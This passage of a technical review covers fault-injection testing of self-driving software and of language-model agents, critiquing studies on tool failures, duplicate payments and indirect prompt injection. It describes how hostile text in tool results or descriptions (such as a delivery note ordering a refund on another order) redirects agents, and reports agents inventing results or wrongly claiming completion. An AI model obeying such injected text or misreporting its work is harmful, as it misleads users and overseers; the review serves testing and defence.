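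The critical faults fell in only 68 of 7,200 frames. One scenario had none, because no other vehicle was in the car's lane. In another, the critical moments came when the software first registered a pedestrian and when the car began to brake. DriveFI made the pedestrian disappear at the first of these moments and made the car accelerate at the second.

Most of the 561 critical faults were outside perception. Faults in the throttle command accounted for 24%, faults in the controller's input for 18%, and faults in an obstacle's class after the software had merged the sensor data for 15%. None of the faults DriveFI selected corrupted the camera's own classification of an object. This makes sense if the other sensors usually correct the camera's mistakes, and it suggests injecting perception faults after the merging step.

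Some of the comparisons overstate the method's advantage. Jha and colleagues calculate a 3,690-fold speed-up by dividing 615 days by four hours. But the 615 days are for one scenario, while the four hours cover three scenarios and exclude about 54 hours of simulating the selected faults. Correcting for both gives a speed-up of about 760-fold, which is still very large but doesn't account for the runs that trained the network.

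The contrast with random injection is also less clear than it looks. The three scenarios had 295,200 candidates, of which 460 were confirmed hazards, or about one in 640. At that rate, 5,000 random draws from the same candidates should have hit about eight hazards, but the random injections hit none. Many of the 5,000 injections were probably of a different kind, such as the bit flips, and some were in scenarios where hazards were rarer.

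The biggest gap is that nobody knows how many critical faults the network missed. It predicts only one step ahead and assumes linear relationships between variables, so it could miss a fault whose effect builds up slowly. Jha and colleagues simulated the faults it selected but did not systematically check those it rejected. They could have estimated the number of misses by simulating a random sample of the rejected faults. If about 1,900 runs had produced no hazard, they could have said with 95% confidence that the network had missed fewer critical faults than the 460 it found. At nine minutes each, the runs would have taken 12 days.

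A targeted search also cannot show how often a car will fail. The 82% is the share of the hazards DriveFI predicted that actually occurred, not the probability that a fault causes a hazard. The method is useful for finding weaknesses to repair and for building a set of difficult scenes for later tests.

### Six distortions at one intersection

Because DriveFI picks the best moment to inject each perception error, it does not show which kind is the most dangerous in general. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) directly compares six kinds of what it calls hallucinations, meaning false perceptions that the control software accepts as real. In one of its examples, an insect was on a car's rear camera, and the software that combined the camera images into an all-round view showed a giant fly blocking the surroundings.

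In the simulation, a self-driving car has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way approach from the left at up to 54 km/h. The car's control software predicts the gaps between them, picks the nearest one it can reach, and adjusts the car's speed to arrive in the middle of that gap. The injector alters the vehicle position data just before the control software receives it.

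The researchers ran 18,356 simulations, 8,695 without injection and 9,661 with it. Both groups included ordinary sensor noise. The table compares the odds of a collision with the odds in the runs without injection, which were about 1 in 100. For events this rare, an odds ratio of 5 means roughly five times as many collisions.

| Distortion | What the injector does | Odds ratio for a collision (95% interval) | Reduction in average minimum distance |
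|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Removes one of the first three vehicles | 5.20 (3.91 to 6.88) | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | Removes all vehicles in a strip 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 (3.69 to 6.54) | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | Rotates all positions by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 (1.94 to 3.27) | 1.72 m |
| Phantom | Adds a vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 (1.53 to 3.17) | 1.60 m |
| Delay | Holds back the data by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 (1.11 to 2.81) | 1.11 m |
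| Linear drift | Multiplies each vehicle's distance from the intersection by a random factor between 0 and 2 | 1.46 (0.68 to 2.74) | 1.52 m |

Overall, injection multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09. It also reduced the average minimum distance between the car and the nearest vehicle from 8.62 to 7.02 metres.

The collision results are fairly convincing because the odds of a collision rose with the probability of a fault. Each run had a set probability of activating the fault, from 1% to 50%. For permanent faults, the injector drew once at the start of the run, and for intermittent faults it drew again in every control cycle of about 14.5 milliseconds. The odds ratio was 0.64 at a probability of 1% and 1.00 at 5%, neither clearly different from no effect. It rose to 2.36 at 10%, 3.47 at 25% and 8.53 at 50%. Permanent faults were more harmful than intermittent ones, with an odds ratio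 of 3.86 compared with 2.34.

The distance results are harder to believe. The average loss was 1.62 metres at a fault probability of 1% and 1.52 metres at 25%, so raising the probability 25-fold did not increase the loss. The figures for permanent faults are also inconsistent. Averaged over the five probabilities, only about 18% of these runs should have contained a fault, yet the average distance across the whole group fell by 1.73 metres. If the other 82% were unaffected, the faulty runs would have had to lose about 9.5 metres on average, more than the 8.62 metres available.

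Something besides the faults must therefore have differed between the two groups. Perhaps the injector slowed the control loop, or the researchers ran the groups under slightly different conditions. They report no pass-through runs, which could have revealed such an effect. The unexplained difference also weakens their argument that linear drift is a hidden danger, which they base on drift reducing distance without clearly increasing collisions. Nascimento and colleagues do recommend that future studies report how many faults were actually activated, especially for permanent faults with a low probability.

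The runs with a 1% probability can serve as a makeshift control because few of the permanent faults occurred in them and the intermittent ones were brief. The odds of a collision were about 13 times as high at 50% as at 1%. This estimate is rough because collisions at 1% were rare, but it supports the main finding that the injected faults caused collisions.

The ranking of the six distortions may not hold elsewhere, because all the runs took place at one intersection. Rotating the vehicle positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision by a factor of 7.23, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect at any angle. Tampering with the first vehicle raised the odds about sixfold, but tampering with the third lowered them to about a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the intersection's layout and traffic. On a motorway, a phantom object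 that triggers hard braking in front of a lorry might be worse than a missed object.

The control software was also simpler than that of a real car, and the perception data came from the simulator. A run could end with the car waiting forever because it found no safe gap. The study counted such runs as collision-free and does not report how often they happened, so a car that kept detecting objects that weren't there could look safe without ever crossing the road.

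### When there is no object list

Some newer driving systems use a single end-to-end model that turns camera images directly into a planned path. Such a model has no object list from which a tester could delete a pedestrian. Corrupting the path on its way to the controller would test the controller and any separate emergency brake, not the model. To test the model, the tester therefore usually has to corrupt the camera images.

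Corrupting images gives a tester much less control than editing a perception module's output. In a modular system, she can delete the car in front from that output and know exactly which error the planner received. With an end-to-end model, she can add fog to the images to try to hide the car, but she can't tell from a change in the model's path whether it missed the car.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who work at NVIDIA, tested the company's 10-billion-parameter driving model, Alpamayo R1. The model uses several camera views and the car's recent motion to predict a path of 64 points over the next 6.4 seconds, along with a short written explanation. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving clips, once with the original images and once with each of eight image corruptions, and measured the average distance between the predicted path and the one the car had taken.

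| Images | Average path error | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 m | |
| Slight noise | 2.01 m | 18.1% |
| Darkened to 40% brightness | 2.06 m | 39.0% |
| Dense fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% |
| Heaviest noise | 2.30 m | 52.7% |

These losses are small compared with the 6.32-metre error that results from assuming the car continues straight ahead at its current speed. Even under the heaviest noise, the model kept most of its advantage over that baseline.

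However, averages can hide dangerous cases, and a few appear in the explanations. In one clip, the explanation changed from keeping distance to the vehicle ahead to keeping the lane on the grounds that no other road user needed attention, which is equivalent to missing an object. Clips in which the car follows another vehicle had the lowest error of the main categories on the original images (1.75 metres), but heavy noise raised it by 0.34 metres, one of the largest increases.

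Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the paths predicted from the original and corrupted images deviated by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it did not. They suggest that changes in the explanation could serve as a warning signal. However, a car on the road has no clean copy of the image to compare with. Under the heaviest noise, the signal also missed 37% of the large deviations and gave a false alarm in 27% of the other cases.

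These deviations are smaller than they sound, because each is the square root of the sum of 64 squared distances, one for each point on the path, rather than an average. Dividing the 21.8 metres by 8, the square root of 64, gives a typical deviation of 2.7 metres per point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also report that 70.6% of the paths under the heaviest noise deviated by more than 5 metres, and say this is enough for the car to leave its lane and cross others at motorway speed. But 5 metres on this scale is only about 0.6 metres per point, well short of a lane's width.

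The rate of changed explanations also needs a better baseline. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run so that identical images would give identical results, but even slight noise can change one word and, with it, the rest of the sentence. The slight noise in their tests changed 18.1% of the explanations while barely affecting accuracy. Rerunning the original images with other seeds would have shown how many explanations change without any corruption.

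The study was open-loop, meaning the predicted path did not affect the images the model received next. In a real car, a small error changes the car's position and therefore the next image. The model may then correct the error, as Apollo and DriveAV often did, or drift further until it receives images unlike any in its training data. An open-loop test cannot show which would happen. It also cannot produce a collision rate, because the recorded traffic does not react to the car. And because the model is compared with one recorded drive, a sensible decision to slow down in fog is scored as an error.

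In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 camera and LiDAR corruptions to recorded data and also injected corruptions into the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat on a public street with a 30 km/h limit. The car had two driving systems, a small end-to-end model that steered from camera images and a modular system that used LiDAR. Some corruptions that looked mild on recorded data led to lane departures or collisions on the road, while others that looked severe had little visible effect.

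Lambertenghi and colleagues' injector is a proxy, like MCP-Injector, but it has to process data as fast as the sensors produce it. Detailed physical models of snow and fog were too slow, so they used a simple formula that keeps a LiDAR point at distance *d* with probability *e*<sup>−α*d*</sup>. With α = 0.02 per metre, for example, the injector removes about half the points at 35 metres.

Simulators avoid the danger of a public street, but an end-to-end model needs realistic images. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites an argument that photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the perception errors have the right distribution. The argument is reasonable for a planner that receives an object list, but it does not help with a model that receives only images.

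*RECAST* (2026) tested one image-based planner in a closed-loop simulator with two methods of drawing the other vehicles. The planner avoided a collision in 22.2% of runs with one method and 63.0% with the other, although the background was the same and neither test included an injected fault. A tester who added fog while using the first method might blame the fog for crashes that the badly drawn vehicles were already causing. Testers should first run every scene without fog, then add fog only to scenes that the planner usually completes safely.

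## Failed and wrong tool responses in language-model agents

In a driving system, new sensor data soon replace a wrong value. A language-model agent usually keeps each tool response in its input until the task ends, so a wrong value can affect every later step. But the agent also has time to retry, query another source or ask the customer. Whether it does depends largely on how the fault appears in its input.

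### From tool call to next action

The shop's refund agent handles each tool call in four steps:

1. The model writes a tool call, such as a request for a customer's order.
2. The client, the program that runs the agent's loop, sends the call to the tool and waits.
3. The client adds the reply to the conversation.
4. The model receives the whole conversation again and chooses its next action.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that a tool failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation. Both the text and the information it leaves out differ between faults. The model can then repeat the call, change its arguments, call a different tool or answer the customer.

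| Fault | Where it enters | What the model reads | What the model cannot tell from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The client stops waiting (step 2) | A message from the client | Whether the tool acted |
| Error message | The tool refuses the call (step 2) | A reason, sometimes only a code | Whether another attempt would work |
| Partial result | The reply ends early (step 3) | An ordinary reply | Whether anything is missing |
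| Plausible wrong value | The tool's data or code is wrong (step 2) | An ordinary reply | Whether the value is true |

If the client has no time limit and the tool never replies, the agent never reaches step 4. No model can recover from this fault, so the client needs a timeout.

Models can fail even after a transient error, when they only need to repeat the call. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) examines 808 such failures by a model trained on fault-free tools. In 53% of them, the model made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly changed arguments. In the other 47%, it made no call and often told the user to try again later. Training under deliberately varied conditions reduced the failures to 702. The model gave up less often, but it made slightly more wrong calls.

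### ChaosLLM

*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) reported early results from a fault injector that wraps each of an agent's tools. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4, a smaller version of it, and o3) attempted five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill. Each fault lasted for the whole run, which was limited to 60 seconds. There were 225 runs, 45 for each fault.

| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer without warning | Timeout or error |
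|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Garbled reply | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| Unreachable tool | 31 | 9 | 5 |
| Slightly wrong reply | 20 | 24 | 1 |
| No reply | 15 | 2 | 28 |

Slightly wrong tool responses caused more than half of the agents' wrong answers. An agent could easily dismiss a garbled response, but a slightly wrong number looked like any other result.

The correct answers overstate how well the agents tolerated faults. In every run that ended correctly despite a tool that never replied, the agent had not called that tool, so the fault was never activated. The models could, for example, multiply 150 by 1.1 without a calculator. Only the trivia task required a tool, because the models needed today's date, and all three timed out on it. When the date tool was unreachable instead, the two GPT-4 models assumed that the year was 2023, which turned an explicit fault into a silent one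 for the user.

### Noticing and recovering

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used harder tasks and measured separately whether agents noticed a fault and whether they recovered. Six models worked through 24 tasks, each with several user requests, in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel-booking service. The injector introduced one fault per run. A separate language model, which didn't know whether there was a fault, read the tool's reply and the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem. Its verdicts matched a human's in 86% of the 92 runs both labelled.

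| Fault | Agent treated the reply as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Tool removed | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Parameter renamed | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The three explicit faults require different reactions, but agents noticed them almost equally often. They noticed wrong values far less often, in 58.8% of cases, although the injector changed numbers by 20% to 60%. That rate overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked correctly.

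A tester needs repeated fault-free runs because two such runs of the same model and task ended in the same final state only 63.3% of the time. A tester who expected every faulty run to match a single fault-free run would have attributed a 40-point loss to the timeout, when the real difference was about 4 points and could have been due to chance. Only removing a tool clearly made the results worse, and some tasks may have been impossible without it.

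Wrong values look harmless in the last column because Kraishan changed only what the agent read. An agent that is given a wrong balance and reports it to the user leaves the account unchanged, so a check of the final state misses the error.

Three of the six models were reasoning models, which write out a longer deliberation before they answer. Kraishan compared each with an ordinary model from the same family. The reasoning models treated faulty replies as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was about the same. The measurement may explain part of the difference in noticing, because a model that notices a problem but doesn't mention it is counted as not having noticed. Reasoning models may do this more often, because they can deal with the problem in their deliberation before writing a message.

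### ToolMaze

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark that also varies how long a fault lasts. Its 400 tasks are built from 270 simulated tools. Each task has a fault-free version and four faulty ones, in which the fault is either explicit or silent ("implicit" in the paper) and either transient or permanent. A transient fault affects only the first call to the chosen tool, and a permanent fault affects every call to it.

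The explicit faults are messages such as "Too Many Requests" or "Tool Permanently Removed". The silent faults are correctly formatted replies whose content makes no sense, for example because it is physically impossible, contradicts itself or answers a different question. Many silent faults should be easier to catch than Kraishan's wrong values. An agent can tell from the reply alone that a shop cannot have −3 items in stock, but it needs other evidence to detect that a count of 12 is wrong.

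At three of the four difficulty levels, an agent can replace a failed tool with another tool or a combination of tools. The injector waits until the agent chooses one of the equivalent tools, then makes that one fail, so the agent cannot avoid the fault by luck but still has a working alternative. The simplest level has no alternative, so the agent should respond to a permanent fault by stopping and reporting it.

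Zhu and colleagues measure recovery as

recovery rate = runs in which the agent met the fault and recovered / runs in which the agent met the fault

An agent recovers by retrying after a transient fault, taking another route, or stopping when no route exists. If it meets the fault in 80 of 100 runs and recovers in 20, its recovery rate is 25%, even if it later fails some of those 20 tasks for other reasons. Like coverage, the recovery rate leaves out faults that were never activated.

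The averages for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were as follows when the prompt warned that tools might fail:

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

Recovery was 54 points lower for silent faults than for explicit ones when the fault was transient and 21 points lower when it was permanent, for an average gap of 37 points. The gap was smaller for permanent faults mainly because agents also handled explicit permanent faults badly. They were good at retrying but much worse at finding an alternative or deciding to stop.

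Completion rates under silent transient faults were much higher with the warning in the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks without the warning and 43.25% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 5.75% to 27.75%. Both completed more than 70% of the fault-free tasks under the standard prompt. The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the task and never to replace a tool's result with its own knowledge, which may encourage it to accept bad values. The warning prompt also tells the agent what to check, such as whether values are reasonable, and allows it to stop.

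Kraishan added a one-line instruction for the agent to check briefly whether each result was what it expected, but saw no such improvement. Detection rose by 0.6 points in one model and 2.5 in another, and both changes could be chance. The results are compatible, since Kraishan's instruction did not specify what to look for and many of ToolMaze's errors are more obvious. A tester should use the finished product's system prompt, because results from another prompt may not carry over.

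### Does a larger model help?

Zhu and colleagues report that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task performance. They fitted straight lines to the results of six open models, with size on a logarithmic scale. For each tenfold increase in size, the share of fault-free tasks completed rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88 percentage points.

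The MCP-Injector study found no benefit from size when it compared models with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. This does not contradict ToolMaze's finding. A sixfold increase is about 0.78 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so ToolMaze's line predicts a gain of only 3.8 points. The MCP-Injector comparison was far too imprecise to detect a gain that small, and most of its faulty runs left no working tool for even a more capable model to use.

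The figure of 3.66 is also less reliable than it looks, because the six models come from four developers and differ in much more than size. The only two from the same generation of one family are versions of Qwen3.5 with 35 and 397 billion parameters. ToolMaze's line predicts that the larger one should complete about 19 points more of the fault-free tasks. It actually completed 0.5 points more in one set of runs and 6.5 more in the other. Its recovery rate for explicit permanent faults was 5.5 and 7.1 points higher, so recovery improved at least as much as ordinary performance in this pair. It seems safer to conclude that a better score on fault-free tasks doesn't guarantee better recovery, and to test the model that the product will use.

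### How the model receives the error

Woo and colleagues tested whether 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, respond differently to the same error depending on how it is presented. They grouped errors by the right response. The model should repeat the call after a transient error, correct the arguments after a fixable one, such as an empty field, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one, such as a refusal of access. They wrote short guidance for each group, for example that retrying the same call "is expected to succeed", and compared five ways of presenting the error.

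| Form | Failed call and reply | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Kept | None |
| Added to reply | Kept | At the end of the tool's reply |
| Merged | Removed | In a note at the end of the user's earlier message |
| New turn | Kept | In a note in a new user message |
| Replaced | Removed | In a note in a new user message |

The note also describes the failed call and repeats the error text. In a few cases, the merged form also needs a new user message and then looks the same as the replaced form.

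In the first experiment, five of six models repeated the call after at most 37% of transient errors when the conversation was unchanged, and one of the five never did. With the merged form, these five models chose the right action after transient and fixable errors almost every time. Part of this improvement comes from the models following the guidance, which tells them what to do. However, in four of the six models, the merged form also worked better than the same guidance placed at the end of the tool's reply.

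As a side effect, the merged form made two Llama models keep calling tools when they should have stopped. Llama 3.3 70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors when the conversation was unchanged and 100% with the new-turn form, but only 2% with the merged form. Under the merged form, Llama 3.1 8B kept calling tools even when the note ended with an explicit instruction not to. For the other models, the two forms performed almost equally well on average. The new-turn form is therefore a sensible default, but testers should check it with their own models.

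Woo and colleagues then built the new-turn form into the software that runs the model. The software had to recognise errors by their wording. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, this change raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from transient faults, on which Qwen3-8B's pass rate, for example, rose from 3% to 43%.

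The software produced no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks. For the explicit faults, the score for final-state agreement fell by 1.1 points in the smaller models and rose by 0.5 in the larger ones. The software gave no guidance for a removed tool because it classed that error as ambiguous. Timeouts and renamed parameters had barely affected the final state in Kraishan's own runs, so there may have been little room for improvement. Wrong values produced no error message for the software to recognise.

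Recognising errors was also difficult on ToolMaze. The software gave the right guidance for 29.8% of the explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. A client that knew the exact kind of each injected fault did 17 to 19 points better. Tool developers could easily supply some of this information by stating in every error message whether a retry can help.

A small test with a coding agent suggests that presentation can also affect honesty. A data service refused access, so the agent could not finish its task. In 12 runs without the new form, the agent reported the problem in seven and wrote a file of invented results in five. With the form, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented no results.

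When a fault is silent, another component must first detect that the tool's reply is wrong. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) add a program that checks each reply and attaches a notice naming the violated rule and the tools available for recovery. They tested it on 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. According to Woo and colleagues, success across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%.

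### Lost confirmations

Telling a model that a retry should succeed is dangerous when the tool moves money. Woo and colleagues warn that repeating such a call may duplicate the action, and their controlled scenarios used only tools that read data. When the refund tool times out, the payment may have failed, may have gone through or may still be in progress, and the model receives the same message in all three cases.

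One established remedy is to make requests idempotent, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. "Set the order's status to refunded" is already idempotent, but "pay the customer €40" is not. A payment system can make the payment request idempotent by accepting a unique key from the caller with each request. It carries out only the first request with a given key and answers any repeat with the original result. The other established remedy is reconciliation, which means checking the payment system's records after an interruption to find out what happened.

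Xu tested both remedies in an unreviewed preprint. In 200 comparisons involving a crash or a repeated request, the full version of the software never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117. With reconciliation removed, the full version still repeated nothing, but it left the outcome of all 100 crashes unresolved. After such a crash, a shop using that version would not pay a customer twice, but it could not tell her whether she had been paid.

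The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, 42 compared with 319 on Linux and 3 compared with 21 on Windows. The full version also keeps durable logs and seals its records against tampering, so idempotency and reconciliation don't account for all of the slowdown. On Windows, the median time per action rose by about 0.09 seconds and the 95th percentile by 1.3 seconds. These delays would probably be acceptable for a refund agent, since its model may take several seconds to write a reply.

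Xu replayed stored model responses, so the study does not show how models themselves react to a lost confirmation. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services for payments, email and other tasks. The instructions asked the agent to carry out every action exactly once, and a ledger recorded what really happened. The most capable models repeated actions at very different rates, depending on the fault:

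| Fault | Runs with a repeated action |
|---|---|
| The action took place, but the confirmation was lost | 0.5% |
| The action was still in progress when the request timed out | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

When only the confirmation was lost, these models checked the records, found the action and did not repeat it. Weaker models repeated it in 18% of runs. The same check could mislead the agent when the action was still in progress. Suppose the refund request times out at 12:00. The agent checks the ledger at 12:01, finds nothing and orders the refund again. The original payment arrives at 12:02, and the customer gets two refunds.

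Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this problem if the tool accepts no key and the possible delay has no known limit. If the original request has been lost, an agent that completes the task must send it again, say within an hour. Suppose instead that the original request is delayed by two hours. During the first hour the agent sees the same evidence, so it sends the request again, and both payments go through. If the delay has a known limit, the agent can wait that long and then check. Otherwise it can only risk a second payment or leave the case to a person.

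Keys remove the dilemma because requests with the same key trigger the action only once, even if the original arrives after the repeat. When Li let every action accept a key, agents used one in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28% to 4%. In the runs that still had a repeated action, the agent had sent its first request without a key or changed the key on the second attempt. Automatic retries by the client reduced the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs with a repeated action, the agent said the task was completed, so testers cannot rely on the agent's report.

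The shop's tester should therefore inject the same timeout message in three situations: when the payment never happens, when it has already gone through, and when it goes through several minutes later. An agent that never retries would pass the second test but leave the customer unpaid in the first. An agent that checks the ledger once and retries if the payment is missing would pass the first two tests but pay the customer twice in the third.

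### Recovery outside the model

Developers can build recovery into the orchestrator, the software that coordinates the model and its tools, instead of leaving it to the model. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes an orchestrator that looks for signs of failure, infers the likely cause, chooses a response and checks the result. It retries after a timeout, repairs malformed arguments and fetches new documents when the old ones are out of date. Limits on attempts, time and cost prevent endless retries.

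On 100 tasks with injected faults, this orchestrator completed 98.8%, compared with 94.5% for one that only retried and 93.8% for one that replanned the whole task. The difference was larger when each could make only one recovery attempt, with this orchestrator completing 94.0%, the retrying one 85.3% and the replanning one 88.2%. This makes sense because a wrong first attempt at recovery matters less when more attempts remain.

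The benchmark favours this approach, however, because its tools always behave predictably and Babu and Agrawal chose both the faults and the responses to them. Woo and colleagues wrote the rules for their error-recognition software before seeing ToolMaze's explicit errors, and it gave the right guidance for fewer than a third of them. An orchestrator would probably also misdiagnose more often with unfamiliar tools.

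Babu and Agrawal also report that their orchestrator let no silent failures through in a separate controlled test. That result depends on a verifier that can detect wrong answers. At the shop, a program could easily reject a refund larger than the order total, but it could not detect from the text alone that a 60-day returns policy was last year's. If the shop adds a version number to each policy document, the program can compare it with the current version number and, if they differ, send the model an error message instead of the old policy.

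## Malicious tool responses in language-model agents

Checking a version number can reveal that a tool returned last year's returns policy, but not that someone wrote the returned text to mislead the agent. Suppose the shop's order lookup returns a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout. The shop expects something like "leave it with the neighbour", but an attacker could type an instruction to refund a different order. The lookup tool works as specified when it returns this note, but the model may then follow the instruction as if it came from the shop.

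This is indirect prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. The note is an external fault, and the inability to make this distinction is the vulnerability that lets it take effect. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction. In OpenAI's own tests of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect ones 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

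### Tool results and tool descriptions

Hostile text can also appear in a tool's description, which explains what the tool does and which arguments it takes. The client usually puts the descriptions of all available tools into the model's input before the model makes any call. Unlike a hostile result, which reaches the model only after the agent calls the tool, a poisoned description could change how the agent uses other, legitimate tools even if it never calls the poisoned one. To inject this fault, a tester has to alter the list of tools rather than a reply, and a filter that checks only replies will miss it.

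Mazumder and Lia treat hostile instructions in tool results and poisoned tool descriptions as separate fault types in AgentCheck. All five of their agents passed ten out of ten scenarios with hostile instructions, and nine or ten out of ten with poisoned descriptions. This is weak reassurance, since ten passes in ten independent trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. They also cite MCPTox, a benchmark for poisoned descriptions, in which attacks on the most susceptible agent succeeded 72.8% of the time.

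Results also depend on how the hostile text reaches the model. In *LivePI* (2026), hostile messages in a group chat worked against every model tested, while hostile emails succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases. The agent software had labelled the group-chat messages as coming from the user, and tool outputs as tool results. Part of the vulnerability was therefore in the agent software, and a developer can fix that part without changing the model.

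### Building the test

Most current tests follow the design of AgentDojo, which pairs a legitimate task with an attacker's goal. Its first version had 97 legitimate tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking) and 629 such pairs. For the shop, one pair could look like this:

- Legitimate task: a customer asks when her order will arrive.
- Compromised tool: the order lookup, whose reply contains the hostile note.
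- Attacker's goal: a refund on someone else's order.
- Task check: the chat gives the right delivery date.
- Attack check: the payment ledger shows a refund on the other order.

Both checks are ordinary programs. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because hostile text that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They also placed the hostile text where an agent doing the task would read it, since otherwise the fault would never become active.

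Task success and attack success have to be checked separately because an agent can complete the user's task while also carrying out the attacker's instructions. According to *INFUSE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, and it often treated the injected instructions as part of that task. A tester who measured only task success would have found little evidence of a problem.

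Measuring only attacks can mislead her just as badly. Suppose the shop's tester compares two agents in 100 attacked runs each, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task done, no wrongful refund | 15 | 74 |
| Task done, wrongful refund | 1 | 16 |
| Task not done, wrongful refund | 3 | 3 |
| Task not done, no wrongful refund | 81 | 7 |

Agent A made 4 wrongful refunds and agent B made 19, but this may not mean A is more secure, because A also failed 84 of the 100 legitimate tasks. To measure how well each agent can issue the refund at all, the tester gives it the attacker's goal as an ordinary order from authorised staff, again 100 times. A issues the refund 10 times and B 95 times. Under attack, A therefore issued the refund 40% as often as it did when staff ordered it (4 times against 10), and B 20% as often (19 against 95). A seems to obey hostile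 notes more readily than B but usually fails to complete the refund. If a developer fixed that weakness, A could become the more dangerous of the two.

AgentDojo includes this control, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It also reports "utility under attack", the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. This share is 15% for A and 74% for B. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it.

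### Results from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer, since that is often all the user reads. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model's capability was only weakly related to its robustness.

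Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, has since turned successful attacks from such contests into a benchmark that AI developers use. Anthropic published results in its July 2026 Claude Opus 5 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests), and OpenAI published results that September in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

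| Model | Anthropic's report (1,130 attacks) | OpenAI's report (1,810 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |

The same model, Sol, scored 20.0% in one report and 27.0% in the other. The reports used different attack sets and may have tested models with different safeguards. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. The table therefore doesn't show how Astra compares with Opus 5.

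### Why an attack rate is not a probability of compromise

An attacker discards the malicious tool responses that fail and reuses those that work, so the attacks can become more effective over time, unlike faults such as timeouts. The average result over all attempts can therefore be a poor guide to what the attacker will achieve.

In Anthropic's test of coding agents, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios. The model's weaknesses were therefore concentrated in some scenarios, and an attacker who finds those can keep targeting them.

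A single text can also reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read a hostile web page that works on 0.2% of them, about 20 will carry out the attacker's instruction.

The measured rate can also overstate the risk, because many agents rarely read hostile text and real attackers usually know less than those in a test. The competitors in Dziemian and colleagues' study saw the preceding conversation and knew the exact action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. This seems too generous to the models, since the rates are averages over participants of very different skill, and an expert working alone might do much better.

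### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is a text the tester chose without regard to the defence, whereas an adaptive attacker revises the text after observing how the defended agent responds. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one attack and little else.

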